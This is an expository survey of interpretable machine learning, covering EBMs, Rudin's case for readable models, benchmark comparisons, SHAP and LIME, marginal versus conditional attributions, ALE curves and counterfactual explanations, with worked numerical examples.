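The researchers could have corrected how the networks handled asthma, for example by retraining them without the asthma column, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and been rated as low-risk by the networks. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see the coefficient for asthma and change it.

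Two decades later, the curves of Caruana and colleagues showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. A doctor can redraw such a curve or set it to zero. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so setting one to zero does not shift the general level of risk. The heart-rate curve revealed that the data had no values between 40 and 120, because someone had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

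Whether the asthma curve is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under usual care.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, call for readable models rather than black boxes with explanations attached. If a post hoc explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. Real explanations therefore have to be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its users can't tell which cases those are.

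An explanation that reproduces a model's predictions may still give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so it could help a linear model imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never used race.

Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. If people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

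Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tables with meaningful columns. When data is limited, many different functions usually predict about equally well. Rudin calls these functions the *Rashomon set*, and if the set is large, it probably contains at least one simple function. Reading a model can also improve accuracy by exposing faults in the data. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

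Rudin suggests a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody may use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

Early comparisons supported this view. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the EBM software, reported that the EBM matched or beat XGBoost's boosted trees on four of five tables. But every model ran at its default settings, and XGBoost gains more from tuning than the EBM does.

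The TabArena benchmark now covers both situations. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) gives its ranking as of the end of October 2026. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest (an average of many decision trees) fixed at 1,000. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each table was than the error of the listed method.

| Model | Settings | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
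|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | default | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | default | 1,859 | 8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | tuned, several models combined | 1,411 | 17% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | default | 1,361 | 18% |
| EBM | tuned, several models combined | 1,254 | 21% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | default | 1,209 | 21% |
| EBM | default | 1,192 | 22% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | default | 1,184 | 21% |
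| Linear model | tuned, several models combined | 988 | 34% |

At default settings, the EBM is level with XGBoost and LightGBM but well behind CatBoost. Tuning and combining models adds 227 Elo points to LightGBM, but only 63 to the EBM and 39 to CatBoost. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM would then beat the EBM on about 71% of tables, and Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained tabular foundation model, would beat the EBM on about 98%. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination of several, has a rating of 1,220.

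The results behind these averages vary widely between tables. On Bikeshare, a table of hourly bicycle rentals, *BAM* (Koike, 2026) reports a typical error of 99.8 bicycles for an EBM without pair terms and 49.4 with them. Pair terms probably help here because demand at eight in the morning depends on whether people are going to work, and separate curves for the hour and the day cannot express that. On Adult, a table about people's incomes, pair terms raised the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.929, and plain logistic regression already reached 0.907.

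Simpler models vary even more. *XNNTab* (2025) compared them with XGBoost on seven tables using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression trailed XGBoost by 0.015 on one table and by 0.616 on another. Single decision trees trailed by 0.015 to 0.19.

No readable method is best in every case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 tables. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities, but the methods had no stable ranking on yes-or-no questions.

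Some researchers prefer to keep the black box and explain it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model made of splines. Predictors built from the black box's explanations came close to the black box, and the paper counts this in favour of pairing a black box with explanations. However, Caruana and colleagues had found that splines missed details that tree-based curves picked up, and that spline models were closer in accuracy to logistic regression, so an EBM might have narrowed the gap.

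Readable models are therefore less accurate than black boxes on many tables, and pretrained models have widened the gap since Rudin wrote. Rudin's proposed rule still holds, because it applies only where accuracy is equal, but it would now forbid fewer black boxes. However, benchmarks can reward a model for learning a harmful rule, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that learned that asthma lowers risk would have scored better.

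### Different curves, same predictions

The curves of an additive model show exactly what it computes, but another set of curves may give the same predictions. Suppose a table contains the same quantity x in two columns. A model can add x from each column, or 5x from one and −3x from the other. Both versions add 2x to the risk score, but in the second, one column appears to lower the risk.

Columns in real tables are seldom identical, but many overlap. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, four of the six largest contributions came from counts of hospital stays: 0.31 for all stays so far, 0.30 for the last twelve months, 0.28 for the last six and 0.21 for the last three. We can safely conclude that frequent stays raised the score by about 1.1. The split among the four columns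 is much less meaningful, and could change if someone removed one of them and retrained the model.

Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) note in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* that pair terms add another ambiguity. Subtracting any amount from the curve for age and adding it to the surface for age and cancer leaves every prediction unchanged. A common remedy is to move everything a single column can express into that column's own curve.

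Overlap between columns also makes repairs less certain. InterpretML's documentation recommends waiting until after training to force a curve to rise or fall steadily, because a correlated column may compensate for the restriction during training. In the pneumonia data, deleting the asthma column before training could let the wheezing column take over part of its effect. Editing the asthma curve after training would still leave any part of that effect that the wheezing curve had already picked up.

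If Rudin's Rashomon set contains many accurate models, one of them is probably readable, but several readable ones may rely on different columns. Rudin accepts that a small change to the data can produce a completely different model, and sees this as an advantage because experts can choose a version that makes sense to them. That answer is reasonable for a hospital that needs a model it can check, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to learn from the curves why patients die.

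The number of curves is a more practical problem. The readmission model has 4,456 terms. That patient's score had to rise almost 5 points from the baseline to reach a risk of 93%, and the six largest terms contributed only 1.5 of those points. A doctor looking only at the top six would miss the terms that produced about 70% of the rise.

Koike objects that even single curves and surfaces are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. His alternative, BAM, adds up a few smooth hills and valleys, each over two columns. For one passenger of the *Titanic*, the whole calculation is

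−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

which means a 13% chance of survival. With 15 such terms, the error on Bikeshare was 66.0. That is far better than the EBM without pair terms, but a third worse than the EBM with them.

### Prototypes and concepts for images and text

An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel. The curve for income means the same thing in every row of a table, but the pixel at row 100, column 80 may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Adding terms for pairs of pixels wouldn't solve this, since a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs and a beak involves hundreds of pixels at once. Point scores are easy to read because they use only a few inputs, but keeping only a few pixels would discard almost all of the photograph.

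Models that people can read directly work a little better on text than on images. A model can give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a passage, which works passably for distinguishing praise from complaints. But it misses meanings that depend on a combination of words, such as "green hand" (a novice), and it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score.

Prototype networks move the readable sum to a later stage. In the design that Rudin describes, a convolutional network first converts the image into internal features. An extra layer then compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs that the network selected during training. For a bird, these might be the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat of another. Each class gets the score

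w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s is the similarity between a prototype and the best-matching part of the image, and w is the prototype's weight for that class. A user can look at the matching pairs and see how much each contributed. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which researchers had built them.

The sum is easy to follow, but a deep network still computes the similarities. It may rate two throats as similar because of their colour, their texture or the blurred background, and readers can't tell which from the pair of pictures.

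*Concept bottleneck models* use named properties instead of example pictures. A network first scores a photograph on concepts that people have chosen, such as "hooked bill" and "red crown". A small model, often a linear one, then computes the label from those scores alone. In effect, the network turns the photograph into a row of a table, and the rest of the calculation is as readable as a point score. If the network has wrongly found a hooked bill, a user can correct that entry and get a new prediction. The same method works for text. For example, a model can score a restaurant review on food, service and price, then add up the scores.

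Someone has to choose the concepts and usually label them in thousands of training examples, and the model loses any information the list leaves out. Training can also push unlisted information into the concept scores. If "hooked bill" can take any value between 0 and 1, the difference between 0.58 and 0.62 could reflect the bird's habitat, and the linear model would use that difference as if it described the bill.

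## Dividing a tabular prediction among its columns

Boosted trees and deep networks don't provide an attribution directly, as an additive model does, so a separate program has to compute one. For a network, the program can use gradients, but LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods for tables, need only the model's outputs on altered versions of the row.

### LIME

A model that is complicated overall may still be nearly linear close to one particular row. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on this. For a loan applicant it works roughly as follows:

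1. The program makes several thousand altered copies of the applicant's row. Each copy keeps a random selection of the applicant's values and has stand-ins for the rest.
2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives each copy z the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original row and σ controls how fast the weight falls. With σ = 2, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 4 only 0.02.
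4. It selects a handful of columns, using a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. It then fits a linear model g on those columns by minimizing Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the black box.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. They can reveal faults that are not visible in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that used the ID would score well on both sets, but the ID would appear in its explanations.

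If the black box is highly nonlinear even near the row, no linear model will fit it well, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how good the fit is. The copies are also random, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty. LIME also has no rule for choosing σ. A small value makes the explanation depend on copies that share nearly everything with the applicant, while a large value lets in copies that share very little.

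### Shapley values

Game theory offers a way to divide credit without a σ. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the proceeds of a joint venture by paying each member the average amount they add over all the orders in which the members could join.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a small decision tree as an example. It gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20, so the prediction for a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above average. If we learn about the fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80. The fever therefore adds 20 points and the cough adds 40. In the other order the amounts are reversed, so averaging over both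 orders gives each symptom 30 points.

For M columns, let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the columns in the set S are known. The Shapley value of column i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out column i, and |S| is the number of columns in S. The second bracket is what column i adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in S come before i.

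No other division of credit satisfies all four of these axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) summarizes:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the total, here 80 − 20 = 60.
- *Symmetry*: two columns that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- *Dummy*: a column that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- *Linearity*: if v is the sum of two other such functions, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. A program can therefore explain each tree in a boosted model separately and add up the results.

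*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a column's credit not fall if the model changes so that the column adds more to the prediction.

An older method for trees fails this condition. It goes through the tree's questions in order and credits each column with the change in the average output at its question. In the tree above, the question about fever comes first, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. If the risk of everyone with a cough rises by 10, cough matters more than before, so its question comes first in the new tree. Its credit then drops from 40 to 25, although its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

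An equal split for the original tree also seems natural to most people. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online participants to divide the 60 points, 30 each was the most popular answer. But it hides the fact that much of the risk comes from having both symptoms together. SHAP interaction values separate this part out. For two columns the joint effect is

v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither) = 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20

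Each symptom then has an effect of 20 on its own, and the joint effect of 20 is split equally between them. The joint effect is the same difference that Qin and colleagues computed for "green" and "hand", except that SHAP averages it over every set of other columns. The result is harder to read than an ordinary attribution because it has a value for each pair of columns, and a table with 18 columns has 153 pairs.

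### Twenty columns and fifty thousand pixels

The Shapley formula needs v(S) for every set of columns. Twenty columns have 2²⁰ sets, or 1,048,576. If a program averages over 100 stand-in rows for each set, the model has to make about 105 million predictions, which takes under two minutes at a million predictions a second. A photograph with 50,176 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ sets of pixels, a number with 15,105 digits, so a program can only evaluate a sample of them.

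Even estimates take much longer for images. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that the SHAP software took an average of 3.4 seconds to explain a logistic regression model's prediction for a row of the Adult income table. It took 281 seconds for a convolutional network that read handwritten digits from images of only 784 pixels.

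KernelSHAP makes such estimates for any model. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression much like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses the right weights. The regression fits

g(S) = φ₀ + (the sum of φᵢ over the columns in S)

to the values v(S), and a set of s columns has the weight

w(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the credits to add up exactly. With 20 columns, a set that contains one column, or all but one, counts almost 50,000 times as much as a set of ten, because a column's effect is clearest when it acts alone or is the only one missing. LIME, by contrast, gives high weights only to copies that keep most of the row.

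In the tree with the extra 10 points for a cough, knowing only about the fever raises the expected risk by 20, and knowing only about the cough raises it by 25. That makes 45, but the credits must add up to 65, since the risk rises from an average of 25 to 90. The regression splits the missing 20 points evenly, which gives the Shapley values of 30 for the fever and 35 for the cough. For larger tables, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs of the model than sampling orders directly.

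Sampling is not necessary for trees. A program can find v(S) for one set S by sending the row down the tree. At a split on a column in S, it follows the branch that matches the row's value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Doing this separately for every set takes on the order of T · L · 2ᴹ steps for M columns and T trees with L leaves each.

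TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together. At each branch it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would arrive there, because the Shapley weights depend on size. This takes only about T · L · D² steps, where D is the depth of the trees. The number of columns no longer matters much, since a leaf at depth 10 depends on at most ten of them. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and a table of 100 columns, the count falls from about 10³⁶ steps to 10⁸, and Lundberg and colleagues report a time of 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes another factor of D. The same shortcut isn't available for an image network, because it has no leaves that depend on a few pixels each.

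### Two ways to fill in a missing column

The definition of v(S) as "the expected output when only some columns are known" can mean two things. *Marginal* replacement fills the unknown columns with values from randomly chosen rows, regardless of what the known columns contain. *Conditional* replacement uses only values that go with the known ones, so a 19-year-old's missing salary comes from other 19-year-olds. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only if the columns are independent.

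A small example shows how much they can differ. A table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with probability one half each. The model f = 10 · x₁ ignores the second column, and we want to explain its output of 10 for the row (1, 1).

| Known columns | v with marginal replacement | v with conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 5 |
| first only | 10 | 10 |
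| second only | 5 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

The two kinds of replacement differ in the third line. Marginal replacement draws x₁ at random even though x₂ is known to be 1, so the average output stays at 5. Under conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, and the output is 10.

With marginal replacement, the first column adds 5 in either order and the second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 5 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever column comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so both get 2.5. The second column receives half the credit although the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v rather than f, and under conditional replacement the second column adds 5 to v when it comes first.

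*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a version of this example to argue for marginal replacement, but the example can also support conditional replacement. The models 10 · x₁, 10 · x₂ and 5 · x₁ + 5 · x₂ give identical predictions for every row that can occur, and conditional replacement gives all three the same attribution, (2.5, 2.5). Marginal replacement gives them different attributions, (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2.5, 2.5), even though their predictions are the same for every real applicant.

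Lundberg and colleagues describe v in TreeSHAP as a conditional expectation, but their algorithm doesn't always compute one. A tree for 10 · x₁ never splits on the second column, so the algorithm assigns 5 to the first column and 0 to the second, which is the marginal answer.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, and each can be changed separately. Someone can type a different income into the form and leave the age as it was, even though the two may be linked in the world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and let the rest vary as they usually do, which is what marginal replacement does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been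 defined with marginal averages.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) took the opposite view and extended KernelSHAP to handle dependent columns. They warn that treating dependent columns as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. However, they judge an explanation wrong when it is far from the conditional values, and whether those values are the right standard is the point in dispute.

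Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, whatever the wider patterns in the data. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's columns by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set up to ten columns to their averages, starting from the top of the list. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That is hardly surprising, since the marginal value of a column in a linear model is

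φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average. Setting the column to its average removes exactly this amount.

A biologist may care more about the data than the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Changing the model can have a similar effect. An elastic net, which biologists use more often for this task, shares the weight among correlated genes, and marginal values reflect that.

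Conditional values can also expose indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years in a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received credit under conditional replacement because it is correlated with the columns that were. Race might similarly receive credit in a lender's model that relied on close substitutes for it. But the credit alone can't show whether the model uses race, relies on a substitute or uses something innocent that is correlated with race. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS applies here too.

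Conditional averages are also harder to compute. If only one row in the training data has the applicant's exact age and income, a simple average over matching rows depends on that single person. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found conditional values highly sensitive to such sparse data. Each set of known columns is also in effect a new prediction problem, and twenty columns can form about a million sets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained tabular models, which need no separate training for each set.

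Researchers still disagree about which version to use. That paper calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as a source of controversy. The marginal version is the better default for explaining a model's decision about a person, because it never attributes any of the prediction to a column that the model ignores.

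### Rows that could not exist

Marginal replacement has its own serious weakness, because it can create rows that describe no real person, such as the student with a mid-career salary. The model was not trained on such rows, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, yet that output counts towards the attribution. LIME's altered copies can have the same fault. Janzing and colleagues' argument provides a partial defence, since a model is a program that accepts any input, and its output for an odd one is still a fact about the program. That may satisfy an engineer looking for bugs, but it is less helpful to an applicant whose explanation depends on the model's output for such rows.

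It also makes deception possible. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can manipulate explanations that rely on altered rows. For example, a lender's program could check whether a row looks real, then apply a discriminatory rule to real rows and a harmless one to the rest. Many of the altered rows would trigger the harmless rule, so the explanation would largely describe that rule. Other attribution methods are also vulnerable. According to Sarpong and Commey, manipulation can produce almost any attribution while hardly changing the predictions.

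Conditional replacement makes this trick harder, because the rows it creates resemble real ones. But it can hide discrimination in another way. If the first column in the example above were a protected characteristic and the second a permitted one, the model would depend entirely on the protected column, but conditional replacement would give that column only half the credit.

### Credit for irrelevant columns

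Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to the theory itself. They call a set of columns sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other columns contain. A column is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any column were dropped. Any other column is irrelevant, and they argue that its score should be 0.

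Shapley values break this rule even for a model with two yes-or-no columns, as Létoffé and colleagues show. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. For the row (1, 1) the output is 1, and changing x₂ makes no difference, so only the first column is relevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only x₁ gives 1, and knowing only x₂ gives (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. The Shapley values are therefore

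φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

The attribution gives all the credit to the irrelevant column and none to the column that determines the prediction. Switching between marginal and conditional replacement wouldn't help, because the two methods agree when columns are independent, as they are here.

The model's predictions for rows unlike the one being explained can also change the ranking of columns. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their subject or background. Yet for an honours student in the sciences, the honours column gets a score of 0. Lowering the model's predictions for non-honours arts students moves the honours column from last place to first.

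The same article checks every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no columns, except the two constant ones, to see how common such cases are. In more than 99% of these functions, an irrelevant column gets a non-zero score for at least one row. But most of these functions look nothing like a model trained on real data, so the figure is weak evidence of how often users are misled in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) does report similar problems in practical decision trees.

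The examples are correct, but they don't show that the Shapley values are miscalculated. Shapley values divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, so the other students belong in the calculation. In the two-column model, x₁ = 1 raises the expected output when nothing else is known and lowers it when x₂ is known to be 1. These effects cancel to give a score of 0, which many users would misread as meaning that the column was unimportant.

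The SHAP software adds errors of its own. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its column rankings with those from exact Shapley values on 3,200 rows from six small tables. The two rankings matched completely for only 3.5% of the rows, though some mismatches may involve columns with nearly equal scores.

The critics have since proposed keeping Shapley's formula but replacing v. In their tool nuSHAP, v(S) is 1 if fixing the columns in S keeps the prediction the same, or within a chosen margin, and 0 otherwise. In the two-column model, the scores become 1 and 0, which meets the critics' standard. For complex models, nuSHAP checks this condition only on a sample of rows, so the guarantee covers only those rows.

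Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five columns from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tables, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The average ranged from 0.05 on one table to 0.84 on another, so the tools sometimes agree quite well, although the researchers conclude that there is essentially no correlation. The two tools also measure different things. The nuSHAP scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so an applicant can't learn from them that income lowered their score by 12 points.

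Marques-Silva was still arguing against SHAP in a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* is more forgiving. It accepts that nobody has defined a perfect attribution but treats this mainly as a problem for researchers to solve. That is a reasonable argument for using SHAP to look for suspicious columns, because an analyst can check each one with other tests. The argument is weaker when the scores are sent to a rejected applicant, who will probably assume that a different value in the top column would have changed the decision.

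## Effect curves and counterfactuals for tabular models

An attribution can show that income lowered a rejected applicant's score by 12 points, but not how much income would have been enough. Effect curves show how a model's output changes as one column varies, and counterfactual explanations give a change that would have reversed the decision. Both methods depend on columns having names and units.

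### Partial dependence

The curves of an additive model are the model itself. For a black box, a program has to compute curves from the outside. The most popular kind, *partial dependence*, sets one column to the same value x in every row, leaves the other columns alone and averages the outputs:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, rᵢ)

Here n is the number of rows and rᵢ is the other columns of row i. Repeating this for many values of x gives the curve. Since the other columns keep their values whatever x is, this is marginal replacement again and creates the same impossible rows.

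Four loan applicants are aged 25, 30, 35 and 40 and have worked for 3, 8, 13 and 18 years respectively. A neural network scores applicants who started work at 16 or later by adding their age and years of work. The training data contained nobody who started earlier, and the network happens to output 100 for such applicants. For realistic applicants, being five years older with the same number of years worked therefore adds 5 points.

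To find the partial dependence at age 25, a program sets all four applicants' ages to 25 and averages the model's predictions. Two of the applicants would then have started work at ages 12 and 7, so the average is (28 + 33 + 100 + 100)/4 = 65.25. The table shows the whole curve next to two alternatives.

| Age | Partial dependence | Average score of applicants this age | Accumulated local effects |
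|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65.25 | 28 | −7.5 |
| 30 | 53.5 | 38 | −2.5 |
| 35 | 45.5 | 48 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 50.5 | 58 | 7.5 |

The partial dependence curve falls by almost 20 points between ages 25 and 35, although age raises the score of every real applicant. Three impossible rows cause the whole fall. Averaging only over applicants who are actually each age, which amounts to conditional replacement, avoids those rows. But the resulting curve rises by 10 points per step, twice the effect of age, because older applicants have also worked longer.

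### Accumulated local effects

The last column of the table gets the steps right. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced this method, called *accumulated local effects* or ALE. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the column's range into intervals with borders z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
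2. For each row in an interval, it runs the model with the column set to the upper border and again with the lower border, and takes the difference.
3. It averages the differences within each interval.
4. It adds up the averages from left to right and shifts the curve so that its mean over all rows is zero.

As a formula,

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

where k runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, i runs over the nₖ rows in interval k, and c is the shift.

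With interval borders at the four ages, the interval from 25 to 30 contains the 30-year-old with 8 years of work. The network gives this applicant 38 points at age 30 and 33 at age 25, a difference of 5. The altered row is realistic, since a 25-year-old can easily have worked for 8 years. The differences for the other intervals are also 5. Years of work can't distort the curve because each difference compares two predictions for the same row, with only age changed.

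The intervals have to be narrow, however. A single interval from 25 to 40 would give a 25-year-old 18 years of work, which brings back the original problem. But very narrow intervals contain few rows, so their averages are noisy. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction model, uses 20 intervals per column.

Apley compared partial dependence curves with accumulated local effects (ALE) curves on 200 simulated rows in which two columns were nearly equal and the true output was x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree with 100 leaves, partial dependence was much too high at low values of x₁, because it averaged over combinations of low x₁ and high x₂ that the data did not contain. The ALE curves came close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 new simulated tables. ALE was close to the truth every time, while many of the partial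 dependence curves were of little use.

ALE also needs less computation. For one column, it needs two runs of the model per row, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one run per row for every point on the curve. With 50 points per column, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs as ALE for one column and 625 times as many for the joint effect of two columns.

Neither curve works well when the effect of one column depends strongly on another. For f = x₁ · x₂, where both columns follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ, partial dependence for x₁ is flat at 0 and ALE is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). Neither curve shows that raising x₁ increases the output for rows with a positive x₂ and lowers it for the rest. Apley thinks the choice between the two curves matters little in such cases, since a reader needs to see the joint effect of the pair. Another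 option is an *individual conditional expectation* plot, which draws a separate line for every row. Here, some lines would rise and others would fall.

### Permutation importance

Effect curves don't rank the columns. *Permutation importance* does so by shuffling one column's values among the rows and measuring how much worse the predictions become:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

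If shuffling the incomes of held-out applicants raises a credit model's error rate from 20% to 29%, income has an importance of 9 percentage points. Calculating this importance requires the true outcomes, which effect curves don't need, and the result doesn't show whether a higher income helps or hurts an applicant.

Shuffling also creates impossible rows, such as a 25-year-old with 18 years of work. Shuffling only among similar rows can avoid this, but it can also hide a column's importance completely. In the earlier example where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is 10 · x₁, shuffling x₁ among rows with the same x₂ changes nothing, so the only column the model uses gets an importance of 0. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that marginal and conditional rankings often differ drastically when columns are highly correlated, and that both have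 serious shortcomings. It proposes a ranking built on ALE instead.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Effect curves and importance scores describe a model's overall behaviour, while a rejected loan applicant wants to know about one decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling the applicant what would have had to be different for them to get the loan. In the paper's example, a lender rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000.

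To find such a statement, a program leaves the model x ↦ f(x) as it is and searches for an altered row x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the applicant's actual row x. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For a neural network, it can search with the gradient with respect to the columns.

The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

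d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between column k's values and their own median. Dividing by it makes pounds and years comparable.

Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the card debt, both in thousands of pounds, and a loan requires 25 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 10. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, these changes would all be enough:

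- an income of £45,000, at a distance of 15/10 = 1.5
- a debt of £2,500, at a distance of 7.5/3 = 2.5
- an income of £35,000 and a debt of £5,000, at a distance of 5/10 + 5/3 = 2.17

The program would report the first. Adding absolute differences tends to produce explanations that are easier to read because they change only a few columns. If the program squared the scaled differences before adding them, it would report about £11,000 more income and £2,000 less debt.

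Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. With an unscaled squared distance, the counterfactuals included races of 0.3 and −0.4 in a column where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed that, but some of the grade averages were then absurd, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, the counterfactuals left earlier grades unchanged. They changed only the test score for three white students, but changed both the test score and race, from black to white, for both black students.

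This is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But the absence of race from a counterfactual doesn't prove that predictions are independent of it. The same network scored the white students, and race never appeared in their counterfactuals.

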